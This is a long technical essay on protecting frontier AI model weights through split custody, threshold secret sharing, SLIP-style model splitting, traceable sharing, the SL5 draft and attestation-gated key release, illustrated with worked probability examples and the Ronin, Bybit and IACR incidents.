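The 60 percent figure, like the results on model completion, is an upper bound on the difficulty. Ordinary training adjusts all of the model's roughly one billion weights, but a thief could keep the stolen layers fixed and search only for the missing matrices. In Llama-3.2-1B, each of these matrices has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million numbers. With four boundaries, the thief would have to find about 17 million numbers.

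The attack mentioned earlier requires a thief to pass the same input through the model at both times, which Long and colleagues consider easy to prevent. But similar inputs might be enough. Suppose the pairs of numbers that one participant passes on form a long, narrow cloud when plotted. After a quarter turn, the cloud points in a different direction, and comparing the two directions reveals the turn even if the individual inputs were different. Real outputs have thousands of dimensions, and a thief would need many samples and some way to tell the cloud's two ends apart. The attack still seems plausible enough to test before anyone relies on the method for a valuable model.

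### Keeping back the most important part

A developer can also choose which part of the model to protect. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model between a trusted machine and a cheaper one that a thief may control completely, such as a customer's laptop. The trusted machine keeps a small but essential part of the weights, and the untrusted machine holds the rest and does most of the computation when the model runs.

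To find the essential part, they use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components, ordered from strongest to weakest. For example, the matrix with the rows (10, 8) and (8, 10) has two components:

| | First row | Second row | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept on the trusted machine | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | 18 |
| Given to the untrusted machine | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
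| Sum | (10, 8) | (8, 10) | |

For the input (1, 2), the whole matrix gives (26, 28). The trusted part gives (27, 27), which is close to the full result, and the exposed part gives (−1, 1), which is useless on its own.

The protected part can be very small. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million numbers, but each component can be stored as two lists of 4,096 numbers plus one number for its strength. The ten strongest components therefore take up about 0.5 percent of the space the full matrix needs.

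Refael and colleagues tested the language models Llama-2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small. For some layer types in each model, removing fewer than ten components from a single block raised perplexity from about 10 to thousands. This is further evidence that a small fraction of the weights can hold much of the value.

However, even a severely damaged model can sometimes be repaired with little training. Refael and colleagues tested repair only on Phi-2, with ten passes over one public dataset of instructions. Versions with 92 to 97.5 percent of the model exposed did not recover, but recovery became easier as more of the model was exposed. A thief could train for much longer on more varied text, as Brown and colleagues did to repair their compressed models. Results from one small model and one dataset do not establish how much of a frontier model a developer could safely expose.

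### Running the divided model

The two machines have to exchange intermediate results for every answer, and these could reveal the protected part. Someone who controlled the untrusted machine could work out a layer's matrix if they had enough of its inputs and the complete output for each. In the example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce (10, 8) and (8, 10), which are the matrix's columns. A layer that takes 4,096 numbers as input would require about 4,096 such pairs.

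SLIP prevents this by hiding the inputs behind random numbers. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime, or 101 in this example.

1. In advance, the trusted machine draws a random mask, here (3, 7). It calculates what the exposed part of the matrix would produce from this mask, which is (−4, 4).
2. When the real input (1, 2) arrives, the trusted machine adds the mask and sends (4, 9).
3. The untrusted machine applies its part of the matrix and returns (−5, 5).
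4. The trusted machine subtracts (−4, 4), which leaves (−1, 1). It adds the result of its own part, (27, 27), and gets the correct output, (26, 28).

The untrusted machine sees only random numbers, provided the trusted machine never uses a mask twice.

Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, prove the security of this exchange and add a check against false replies. Suppose the trusted machine also draws the secret numbers 2 and 5. It multiplies the rows of the exposed part by these numbers and adds them, which gives 2·(1, −1) + 5·(−1, 1) = (−3, 3). For the masked input (4, 9), a correct reply must satisfy

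2·(first number) + 5·(second number) = −3·4 + 3·9 = 15.

The reply (−5, 5) passes. A false reply of (−5, 6) gives 20 and fails. An untrusted machine without the secret numbers has a 1 in 101 chance of getting a false reply accepted. With a 61-bit prime, the chance is below 1 in 10^18.

Both papers assume that the developer has divided the model safely. Jain and colleagues define a split as safe if the exposed part gives a thief no real advantage over someone who can only send queries to the model. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that such a split exists for every language model. The masks stop a thief from extracting the protected components from the exchange, but they can't stop the thief from relearning them through training.

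The position of the divided layers matters too. In the original SLIP protocol, the untrusted machine runs some layers by itself. If a single divided layer lies between two of these, the untrusted machine calculates that layer's input and receives its output, so it can collect the input-output pairs it needs despite the mask. Jain and colleagues avoid this by dividing every layer and masking every input after the first.

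SLIP is also less useful for split custody than the small size of the protected part suggests. To prepare the masks, the trusted machine needs the exposed part of each divided matrix as well as its own. If every layer is divided, the trusted machine therefore holds the entire model, and a thief who breaks into it doesn't need the other machine. Preparing the masks also takes about as much arithmetic as the untrusted machine later does on the divided matrices. Refael and colleagues estimated that the trusted machine would perform only 1.5 percent of the operations in a simplified version of Llama 2, but they didn't count this preparation.

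## Dividing shares among developers, cloud providers and auditors

How well key sharing protects a model depends on how likely a thief is to collect enough shares, and that depends on who the custodians are and what they have in common.

### Theft and loss over ten years

In the running example, the developer has weight 3, the two cloud providers have 2 each, the two auditors have 1 each, and the reconstruction threshold is 6. Suppose a thief has an independent chance p of 5 percent a year of breaching each custodian. Five of the ten groups of three custodians can rebuild the key, as can all five groups of four and the group of all five. These groups produce the 0.06 percent risk of theft given earlier, which is now a yearly risk:

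5p^3(1 − p)^2 + 5p^4(1 − p) + p^5 = 0.06%

Each term multiplies the number of authorised sets of one size by the chance that the thief breaches exactly the members of one such set. The first term makes up 95 percent of the total, so the risk grows roughly as the cube of p. If p were 10 percent, the risk would be 0.45 percent. These inputs and the other probabilities used with the running example are illustrative, and are more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting a theft.

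A stolen share remains useful until the custodians refresh their shares. Over ten years, the chance that a thief breaches a given custodian at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent. Using 40 percent for p in the formula gives a 20 percent chance that the thief gets the key. If the custodians refresh their shares every year, the thief has to breach enough of them within one year, and the ten-year risk is 1 − (1 − 0.0006)^10, or 0.6 percent.

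Loss works the same way. The key is unrecoverable once the missing shares have a total weight of at least 4, which is true of five pairs of custodians and of every larger group. If each custodian has an independent chance q of 1 percent a year of losing its share, the chance that the key becomes unrecoverable is

5q^2(1 − q)^3 + 10q^3(1 − q)^2 + 5q^4(1 − q) + q^5 = 0.05%

Over ten years this comes to 4 percent if nobody replaces lost shares, and to 0.5 percent if the custodians replace them every year.

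### When one event breaches several custodians

The calculation changes a great deal if a single event can breach several custodians at once, which is called a common-cause compromise. Suppose there is a chance c of 1 percent a year that such an event gives a thief all five shares. The yearly risk is then

c + (1 − c) · 0.06% = 1.06%

| Chance that a thief gets the key | One year | Ten years, no refresh | Ten years, yearly refresh |
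|---|---|---|---|
| Independent breaches only | 0.06% | 20% | 0.6% |
| With a 1% common-cause risk | 1.06% | 28% | 10% |

Neither better security at each custodian nor more frequent refreshing of the shares helps much against this. Halving p to 2.5 percent lowers the yearly risk only from 1.06 to 1.01 percent. Refreshing the shares every month instead of every year lowers the ten-year risk only from 10.1 to 9.6 percent.

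The common cause would have to occur less than once in about 1,700 years to add no more risk than the independent breaches do, and no organisation could show that from experience. The independence of five custodians therefore has to be judged from how they are set up, and outsiders can check it only by looking for things the custodians share.

A common cause that exposes fewer custodians creates much less risk. If it exposed only the developer and one cloud provider, with a combined weight of 5, the thief would still need one of the other three custodians, and the yearly risk would be 0.2 percent instead of 1.06 percent.

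### Four keys in one company

Cryptocurrency businesses have relied on quorums for years. Their systems usually give each participant a separate signing key instead of a share of one key, but both approaches require a minimum number of participants.

A bridge lets users move funds between Ethereum and Ronin, a blockchain built by the company Sky Mavis. In 2022, a withdrawal from the bridge needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. On 23 March of that year, thieves used five validators' keys to withdraw 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar.

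According to Sky Mavis' *Back to Building*, the thieves deceived one of the company's employees and then got into its systems. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so this gave the thieves four signatures. The fifth came from a validator run by a separate organisation, the Axie DAO. In November 2021, Sky Mavis was overloaded with users and asked the Axie DAO for help, and the DAO let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

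The next table shows how much this mattered, again assuming that a thief has a 5 percent chance a year of breaching each organisation.

| Who controls the nine validators | Chance that a thief gets five signatures |
|---|---|
| Nine independent organisations | 0.003% |
| One company has four, and five others have one each | 1.1% |
| The company can also sign for one of the others | 5% |

By March 2022 Ronin's 5-of-9 rule gave no more protection than a single custodian would have. The concentration of keys and the forgotten permission did far more harm than the small number of validators, which Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) blamed. Nine validators would have been plenty if they had been independent.

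Ronin raised the threshold to eight and replaced the four Sky Mavis validators. However, an 8-of-9 rule stops working if two validators are unavailable, and Sky Mavis had originally chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. The company also planned to expand to 21 validators within three months and eventually to more than 100, but adding validators helps only if different organisations run them.

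Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals and noticed the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. A developer whose weights were copied would not get even that late warning. The developer also could not make up for the theft as Sky Mavis did, by promising to repay its users, partly with money from new investors.

### Three signers, one screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost more than $1.4 billion on 21 February 2025 from a wallet that required three signatures for each transfer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the signers all relied on the same web application, Safe Wallet, and trusted what it displayed. The attackers had altered the application, so the signers handed over control of the wallet while believing they were approving what *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications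 of the ACM, describes as a routine transfer from an offline wallet to an online one.

The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which promotes the software, traced the attack to a single compromised machine belonging to a Safe Wallet developer. The companies involved agree on this, but Bybit (2025) stresses that its own infrastructure was intact, while the Safe Wallet team stresses that outside reviewers found no vulnerability in its source code. Rivas and colleagues, of the security company NCC Group, also fault the signers for approving the transaction without checking it carefully.

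The attackers succeeded without stealing any of the three signers' keys, and a higher threshold would not have stopped them if the additional signers had looked at the same screen. Custodians of a data key could be deceived in the same way. If they all used the developer's software to see which machine was asking for their shares and why, a thief who controlled that software could collect shares from five honest and well-guarded organisations. Each custodian therefore needs its own way of checking requests, preferably with software from a different supplier.

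Investigators attributed both thefts to North Korea's state-backed Lazarus Group. The custodians of a frontier model would have to expect similarly skilled attackers, who look for whatever the members of a quorum have in common.

### A quorum that could not open its own secret

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, had the opposite problem in its 2025 election, which it ran on Helios, a voting system that encrypts ballots. The three members of the election committee each held part of the key material, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result, so no two members could collude to read individual votes.

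One of the three trustees irretrievably lost their private key, which IACR (2025) called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The association could not determine the result, so on 21 November it voided the election and announced a new one. It also said it would switch to a 2-of-3 rule and give its trustees written instructions.

With the illustrative figures used earlier, the two rules compare as follows.

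| | 3-of-3 | 2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Key unrecoverable, if each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a share | 3% | 0.03% |
| Key stolen, if each trustee has a 5% chance of a breach | 0.01% | 0.7% |

The switch makes loss about 100 times less likely and theft about 58 times more likely. It also allows two trustees to collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. The trade is probably sensible for an association that has just had an election fail because of a missing key.

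The case is a warning because these trustees were experts in cryptography and had no reason to sabotage the vote. The association could ask its members to vote again, but a developer that loses its only key to a model would have to retrain it.

### Adding up what custodians share

These incidents suggest a simple test for any arrangement. For each thing that several custodians depend on, the designers add up those custodians' weights and compare the total with the reconstruction threshold. The next table does this for some plausible dependencies in the running example.

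| Dependency | Custodians affected | Total weight | Enough to rebuild the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same login service | Developer and one auditor | 4 | No |
| Shares stored on one provider's servers | That provider and both auditors | 4 | No |
| Same government | Developer and both providers | 7 | Yes |
| Same software for approving requests | All five | 9 | Yes |

A total below 6 can still be a problem. If both auditors stored their shares with one of the cloud providers, a thief who breached that provider would then need to breach only the developer or the other provider. The yearly risk would rise from 0.06 to 0.5 percent, even though the listed custodians and their weights would be unchanged. Permissions and hosting arrangements change over time, as they did at Ronin, so the designers have to repeat the test regularly.

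A shared jurisdiction is harder to remove than shared software. A government with authority over the developer and both cloud providers can demand shares with a total weight of 7. To keep its total below the 6 needed for reconstruction, custodians with a combined weight of at least 4 must be outside its authority, for example both cloud providers. But a combined weight of 4 is also enough to block reconstruction. If both providers were in the same foreign country, its government could order them to withhold their shares and lock the developer out of its own model.

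However the shares are weighted, if a group of custodians cannot rebuild the key, the custodians outside it can block reconstruction by refusing to take part. A developer that wants protection from its own government must therefore accept that custodians beyond that government's reach have a veto. Spreading those custodians over several countries at least prevents any single foreign government from controlling the veto.

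### The developer

The developer differs from the other custodians because it once had the whole model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that collecting data and training a large language model involves many teams, so many people end up with access to the weights. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, and only for as long as necessary. A dedicated team should track who has access and how they use it.

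Under split custody, a natural time to withdraw most of this access is when the dealer distributes the shares. A single copy of the weights left with the developer would bring the yearly risk back to at least 5 percent. The other custodians can check that their shares are correct, but no calculation with those shares can prove that the developer has deleted its copies. To confirm deletion, they would have to rely on inspections or trust the developer.

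Because the developer has a weight of 3, its security also matters more than any other custodian's. The next table shows the yearly risk if one custodian has a 20 percent chance of a breach and each of the other four still has a 5 percent chance.

| Custodian with weaker security | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06% |
| One auditor | 0.13% |
| One cloud provider | 0.16% |
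| Developer | 0.24% |

Even two weak auditors, at 0.19 percent, would do less harm than one weak developer. If the developer's share is hard to guard because so many of its people have handled the model weights, the designers should consider giving the developer less weight in the scheme. The developer may resist this, since it paid for the model and will want to be sure it can recover it.

### The cloud provider

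A cloud provider may both store a share and run the model. Its share has weight 2 out of the required 6, but running the model may give it the entire model, since every running copy is complete. If one provider runs the model without special protection, a thief who breaches that provider needs no shares, and the yearly risk is at least 5 percent. If both providers do so, the risk is 1 − 0.95^2, or almost 10 percent, about twice that of a single safe.

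Enclaves may reduce this exposure, but the shares themselves mainly protect models that nobody is running.

Archived models are safer if the providers that hold their shares do not also run the current model. A thief who breaks into the hosting provider may then get the current model but no shares of the archived ones. This separation may be hard to arrange, because few companies can host a frontier model, and a custodian that hosts nothing for the developer may charge more to guard a share or take the job less seriously.

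A provider may also compete with the developer in AI or have a contract dispute with it, and the two providers can block reconstruction if they act together.

### Should auditors hold shares?

Auditors do not need a share of the key to test a model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how to run safety tests inside trusted hardware while keeping the weights confidential. Attestation lets the auditor check that the agreed test ran. If the model's structure is already public, only the weights have to stay secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar approach for rival states, in which each could examine the other's models with code that both had approved. Comparing the code and weights could show whether the tested model was the one in use.

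A right to test a model gives an auditor no control over its key. Auditors can also hold keys for a more limited purpose. *TRUST* (2026) proposes a way to audit the reasoning an AI system produces on its way to an answer. It encrypts each step with a separate key and gives auditors only the keys for their assigned steps and the steps immediately before those. A threshold scheme protects the distribution of the keys, but the auditors get no control over the model's weights.

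The case for giving auditors a share of the data key is therefore about control. If no one can decrypt the weights without an auditor, the developer cannot secretly move the model to another site or give it to a government or business partner. The running example doesn't give auditors this veto, but the nested rule described earlier does, because it requires an auditor as well as two of the other three custodians.

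The argument against giving auditors shares is that every custodian is another target. Auditors may well be smaller than developers and cloud providers and have fewer security staff. An auditor that held a share would need the same scrutiny as the companies it audits. Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing the security of AI companies seventh in importance among the field's tasks, which suggests that the methods for checking such companies are unfinished. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for a company that sells these audits.

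Auditors can also be slow to respond. Decrypting the weights quickly may be essential after a data centre fire, or if the developer has to move the model away from a site under attack. For example, the developer and the providers might each be able to respond within an hour 90 percent of the time, but auditors only 50 percent because they keep office hours.

| | Developer and providers only, 2-of-3 | Running example | Nested rule with auditors' veto |
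|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, if every custodian has a 5% risk | 0.73% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Theft, if auditors have a 20% risk | 0.73% | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Theft, if the auditors' shares are public | 0.73% | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Loss, if every custodian has a 1% risk | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Key unavailable within an hour | 3% | 13% | 27% |

Poor security at the auditors is a fairly weak objection to giving them shares, because the threshold is high enough to offset their weight. Even if both auditors published their shares, a thief would still need two of the other three custodians, as in the arrangement without auditors. If the designers added the two auditors but kept the threshold at 4, the developer and one auditor could rebuild the key, and the yearly risk would rise from 0.73 to 1.2 percent.

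Delay is the more serious drawback. With the veto, the key cannot be obtained within an hour 27 percent of the time, nine times as often as without auditors. If the auditors kept someone on call and could respond 90 percent of the time too, that figure would fall to 4 percent. Stopping a model does not require its key, so a slow auditor would not delay an emergency shutdown.

Giving auditors a veto seems reasonable for archived models, because the developer rarely needs those models in a hurry. For a model in daily use, a veto is worth having only if the auditors are available around the clock. Even then, auditors can use it to control when the weights are decrypted, but not what happens to the weights afterwards.

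### Tracing a share that a custodian has sold

All of these probabilities cover only theft from a custodian, but a custodian or one of its employees might also sell a share. In an ordinary scheme, the seller runs little risk of being identified, because the share can be hidden inside a program that uses it without displaying it. Traceable secret sharing makes it possible to identify whose shares such a program contains and to prove it to others.

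In *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*, Hoffmann (2024) describes Boneh, Partap and Rotem's 2024 definition of traceable secret sharing. Colluding custodians, who hold fewer shares than the threshold, put them into a "reconstruction box". A buyer who enters the missing shares receives the secret. An investigator can use the box but can't look inside it.

The 3-of-5 Shamir example modulo 11 shows why this is enough. Suppose custodians 1 and 2 have entered their shares, 3 and 9, into a box that always calculates correctly. The investigator enters invented shares for two other custodian numbers.

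| Custodian number entered | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented share | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The box's answer | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

1. For number 3, raising the share by 1 raises the answer by 1. For number 4, it raises the answer by 4. These differences are the interpolation coefficients that the box used for the two numbers.
2. If the box contains the custodian numbers a and b, the coefficient for a number x is a/(a − x) · b/(b − x). Its inverse is (1 − x/a)(1 − x/b), a polynomial of degree 2 in x.
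3. The inverses of 1 and 4 modulo 11 are 1 and 3, so the polynomial equals 1 at x = 3 and 3 at x = 4. It also equals 1 at x = 0.
4. Only 1 + 4x + 6x^2 fits these three values. It is zero at x = 1 and x = 2, so the box contains the shares of custodians 1 and 2.

In a real scheme, the dealer draws the custodian numbers at random from a huge range and tells each custodian only its own. Otherwise, the investigator might easily enter a number already in the box, and the box would then be unable to calculate the secret. Each share must include its number, which doubles its length to 64 bytes for a data key. The first traceable scheme, from 2021, was far less practical because the length of its shares grew with the square of the length of the secret.

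The secret numbers also protect innocent custodians from being framed. The investigator receives a tracing key, which lists the result of applying a one-way function to each custodian's number. The investigator can apply the same function to a number extracted from the box and find its owner in the list, but would have to reverse the function to obtain an innocent custodian's number.

### Tracing with remainders

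Boneh, Partap and Rotem left open whether remainder schemes, which are convenient for custodians with unequal weights, could be made traceable. Hoffmann shows that they can, using a scheme by Mignotte in which the secret is a large number and the shares are its remainders.

Suppose a custodian with the modulus 11 has put its share, 5, into a box that needs one more share. The investigator enters the modulus 101 with the remainder 0, and the box returns 808. With the remainder 1, it returns 203. Both answers leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 11, because the share in the box is the same each time. Their difference, 605, is therefore a multiple of 11. Since 605 is not a multiple of 13, the share in the box cannot have come from a custodian with that modulus.

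The real moduli come from a long public list, but each custodian keeps its own modulus secret. The investigator must try every number on the list, so the list must be short enough to search but too long for anyone to guess a particular custodian's modulus. Hoffmann makes guessing harder relative to searching by having the dealer hash each share together with its modulus and a random string. With 2^40 moduli and 40-bit strings, for example, tracing takes on the order of a trillion steps per share, while framing an innocent custodian requires guessing one of 2^80 possibilities.

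This version also doubles the length of a share. Its secrecy is not perfect, since an unauthorised group can rule out some secrets, but enough possibilities can remain to protect a random key. The dealer gives a custodian more weight by drawing that custodian's modulus from a range of larger numbers.

Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) extend traceable sharing to every rule that a circuit of "and" and "or" gates can express, including the nested rule with the auditors' veto. Farràs and Guiot (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, aim for traceability that holds regardless of anyone's computing power.

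### How much tracing deters

Suppose a buyer offers $5 million for a share, and the custodians' contract imposes a $100 million penalty on anyone whose share is found in a reconstruction box. Selling then loses money on average if the chance of being traced is more than 5 percent. That chance depends mostly on whether an investigator gets hold of the box. A criminal who advertises shares to strangers runs a real risk of being traced, but an intelligence service that buys them for its own use would not show the box to anyone.

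Tracing also works only when the sellers' combined weight is below the threshold. If the developer and one cloud provider sell a box built from their shares, with a combined weight of 5, an investigator can identify both. If an auditor joins them, they can rebuild the key and sell that instead, and the key contains no trace of the shares that produced it. Traceable sharing therefore deters groups below the threshold more than groups that can already rebuild the key.

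Even a successful trace shows only whose share leaked. The custodian may have sold it, lost it to a thief or surrendered it to a government. A contract could make custodians liable in all three cases. This would encourage them to guard their shares better, but some auditors might then refuse the job.

The protection against false accusations depends on an honest dealer, because the dealer knows every custodian's secret number. A developer that acted as dealer and kept these numbers could frame an auditor. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) also point out that earlier traceable schemes assume that all the distributed shares are valid.

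Feldman's check is difficult to combine with tracing, because its published numbers would let anyone test whether a share is genuine. The box could then detect the investigator's invented shares and reject them. The tracing key allows the same test, so the investigator has to keep it secret. The usual refresh is also difficult to combine with tracing, because each custodian has to calculate a value at every other custodian's number, and those numbers are secret in a traceable scheme. A consortium that wants verification, refresh and tracing together therefore needs a scheme designed for all three.

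Custodians can record legitimate use of the weights with an accountable threshold signature scheme, in which a quorum signs jointly and every signature identifies the members who took part. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, show how the signers can refresh their shares of the signing key without changing the public key or the threshold. If the custodians had to sign each decryption request with such a scheme, an auditor could later see who had approved it. But a thief who had already collected enough shares of the data key could decrypt the weights without leaving such a record.

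## Releasing and running weights held in shares

Secret sharing protects a model in storage, but an ordinary chip must be able to read the weights to run the model. Once the custodians have rebuilt the data key, 2 terabytes of readable weights go into the memory of at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and a thief who breaks in there needs no shares to steal them. Corvex (2026), an AI infrastructure company, says that the main processor usually decrypts the weights and copies them to the graphics chips, where the host machine's operator can inspect them.

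The custodians can limit this exposure by releasing the key only to hardware that provides evidence of which program it is running, or by having the model run in a specially secured building. They can also compute on the shares directly, so the weights never exist in one place.

### Two approvals or two shares

A company can require two people to approve every use of a key without splitting the key. One server holds the whole key, and a program on that server releases it after two authorised people agree. An administrator who can change the program or read the server's memory can get the key without any approvals, so requiring ten instead of two would not help.

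With threshold release, each custodian decides whether to send its share. A corrupt administrator at one custodian can send that custodian's share but cannot produce the others. An approval server has the same 5 percent yearly risk as a single safe, however many people have to approve, compared with 0.06 percent for the running example if breaches are independent.

Approval rules are easier to manage than shares, because an administrator can replace an approver by editing a list, while replacing a custodian means issuing new shares and destroying the old ones. But anyone who can edit the list can also add approvers. The two methods work well together, since each custodian can require approval from two of its employees before releasing its share.

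Splitting a key inside one company may add less security than it seems to. If the same administrators run all the servers holding the shares, they can collect the shares as easily as they could bypass an approval program.

### What the SL5 draft requires

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues builds on the same US catalogue of controls as RAND's SL3 framework. It requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations (dual authorisation). Each organisation defines which operations are sensitive, with particular emphasis on those involving protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest of five clearance levels. The organisation can enforce the rule with split keys or an approval workflow, so it could comply without secret sharing.

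The draft also requires "Weight Enclaves", which are much larger than the enclaves inside chips. A Weight Enclave is an isolated network in one building that contains every system with direct access to the weights. Only tested and signed code may run there, and staff may not write and run code interactively. Two Weight Enclaves may not have a direct network connection, so large transfers between them must travel on encrypted disks.

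Hardware at the boundary of each Weight Enclave limits how much data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a figure, because the limit depends on the size of the model and the threat. They assume that the model is much larger than the output it needs to send, which is plausible for a model that does research inside a laboratory but doubtful for a popular product. At about 4 bytes per token, the limit of 1 gigabyte a day used earlier allows 250 million tokens a day, or 2,900 a second, enough to serve about 70 people at 40 tokens a second each. A limit 1,000 times higher would serve 70,000 people, but 2 terabytes of weights could then leave in two days.

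None of these controls on approvals, Weight Enclaves or bandwidth requires custody to be split across organisations. For connections between buildings, the draft does require two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It has no similar rule requiring independence among the people or organisations that control the keys.

Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but it does not bind either company. Anthropic's published work on running models in enclaves also assumes a single owner. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, which Anthropic wrote with the security company Irregular, describes the model owner as one of typically three parties, and usually as the organisation that trained the model.

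The SL5 draft forbids any connection between the protected network and external networks, so an outside custodian could not send its share over the internet. Its staff could carry the share in by hand, which is reasonable for a model that starts once a month. If every custodian instead kept its share on a device inside the building, whoever controlled the building could attack all the devices, and the separation between custodians would be largely lost.

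### How a key reaches attested hardware

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that an enclave encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation. This protects the data even if the operating system is compromised. Before sending an enclave a secret, the sender can ask for attestation.

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this exchange. It is meant for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, including clouds that a country requires to stay within its borders. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware meets them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how a key broker, the service that controls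 the decryption key, checks a machine.

1. The protected program asks the broker for a challenge. The broker issues a new one each time, so nobody can reuse the answer from an earlier launch.
2. The main processor signs evidence that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a transport key. If the conditions require it, the graphics chip provides evidence too.
3. The broker checks the signatures and the chain of certificates behind them, whether anyone has revoked those certificates, and whether the evidence is recent.
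4. If everything matches, the broker seals the decryption key to that program, so that other software on the machine cannot open it. Otherwise it sends no key.

If an attacker changed the program to copy the weights to a disk, its measurement would change and the broker would not release the decryption key. The host's operator carries the messages, and without the transport key could pass genuine evidence to the broker and then read the decryption key from the reply.

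OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Outsiders can run a public suite of 91 tests, but these use invented certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip, so passing them shows only that the software follows the rules. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, with a placeholder for the key, so a developer would still need to test the actual machines.

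The most serious limit is that the broker cannot tell a signature made by genuine hardware from one made with a signing key extracted from such hardware. An attacker with an extracted key could forge evidence that a program is running in an enclave when it is not, and receive the decryption key.

Similar services are already on the market. Corvex checks the hardware before releasing a key held by the model's owner, and protects the transfer with a method designed to resist quantum computers. CoreWeave, a cloud company, has announced a service in which the customer keeps the keys and can demand attestation before releasing them. These descriptions come from company announcements, not independent tests. In both designs, as in OPAQUE's, whoever controls the single key service controls the model, so the custodians' problem remains.

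### Replacing the broker with a quorum

The custodians could take over the broker's role together. The arrangement below combines known parts but is not an existing product. Suppose a cloud provider wants to start the running example's model in an enclave.

1. The program in the enclave creates a transport key and collects a challenge from each of the five custodians.
2. It hashes the five challenges together, and the hardware signs evidence that includes this hash, the program's measurement and the transport key.
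3. Each custodian receives the evidence and the list of challenges. It checks that its own challenge is on the list and that it has approved the program.
4. Each custodian that agrees encrypts its share with the transport key and sends it.
5. When the shares in the enclave reach a total weight of 6, the program rebuilds the data key, erases the shares and decrypts the weights.

If the developer, one cloud provider and one auditor respond, they send 192 bytes of shares in total. The host's operator passes on the messages but cannot read them. With threshold decryption, the custodians could send partial results instead of shares, so even the enclave would never hold their joint private key.

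In the usual design, a thief who takes over the single broker gets the data key. In this construction, the thief would have to take over custodians with a total weight of 6 or persuade them to accept false evidence. But all five custodians rely on the same chip makers' signatures, so one extracted signing key could deceive all of them. A higher threshold does not prevent this kind of common-cause compromise.

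Registering individual chips would help. The manufacturer builds a unique identity key into each chip, so an auditor could visit the data centre before the model starts and record which chips are there. The custodians could then reject evidence from any other chip. A thief would gain nothing by buying a chip of the same type and extracting its key, and would instead have to attack a registered chip, probably inside a guarded building.

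The custodians also have to understand the program they approve. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, point out that attestation evidence is useful only to the extent that the recipient can interpret it. An auditor can easily compare two fingerprints, but needs skilled staff to establish that the program will not reveal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe how an attacker can extract data by combining operations that are each permitted. Every software update also changes the fingerprint, so the custodians have to repeat the review each time.

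The custodians also could not approve each launch of a popular model by hand. A service with 1,000 copies, each restarting once a month, would need the key about 33 times a day. The custodians would have to approve a list of programs and chips and let software answer each request. Alternatively, one enclave could obtain the key from the quorum and pass it to other attested enclaves. This would eliminate most requests to the custodians and reduce how much their shares leak through repeated use, but that enclave would in effect be a single broker again.

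### The cost and limits of enclaves

Enclaves first became common on CPUs, which are slow at running language models. In *SpliTEE* (2026), Llama-3B took on average 14 times as long in an Intel enclave as on an unprotected GPU. It took 13 times as long on the same CPU without the enclave, so most of the delay came from using a CPU instead of a GPU. Qwen-4B, a slightly larger model, took almost 83 seconds for 800 tokens in the enclave.

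Sharing the work between an enclave and an ordinary graphics chip is faster. *SecureInfer* (2025) describes a system that took 2.06 times as long as the graphics chip alone and produced 8.44 tokens a second. But only selected parts of the computation run in the enclave, so a thief who controls the graphics chip may get whatever weights it uses, and a large part of a model can be worth stealing.

Newer graphics chips can protect their own memory, which avoids this division. Forough and colleagues list NVIDIA's H100 among the available platforms, but they count the performance of such enclaves with large language models as an open problem. A frontier model runs on many chips, and the data passing between them also needs protection. CoreWeave says it intends to offer this protection on NVIDIA's Rubin systems, which it expects to receive in the last quarter of 2026.

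Speed is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, but physical attacks remain one. The weights must be unencrypted somewhere in the chip while it computes with them. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chip makers exclude such attacks from the threats they promise to resist, and that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on an enclave in the main processor, so a failure there can expose the graphics chip as well.

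The host has physical possession of the machine, so an enclave offers much less protection against a provider whose management cooperates with an attacker, or a government that can order the provider to give its engineers access, than against the provider's curious employees or a thief who breaks in over the network, whom it may stop. Thiergart and colleagues want future chips to detect tampering and, where appropriate, erase their secrets, but expect such features to take years to develop.

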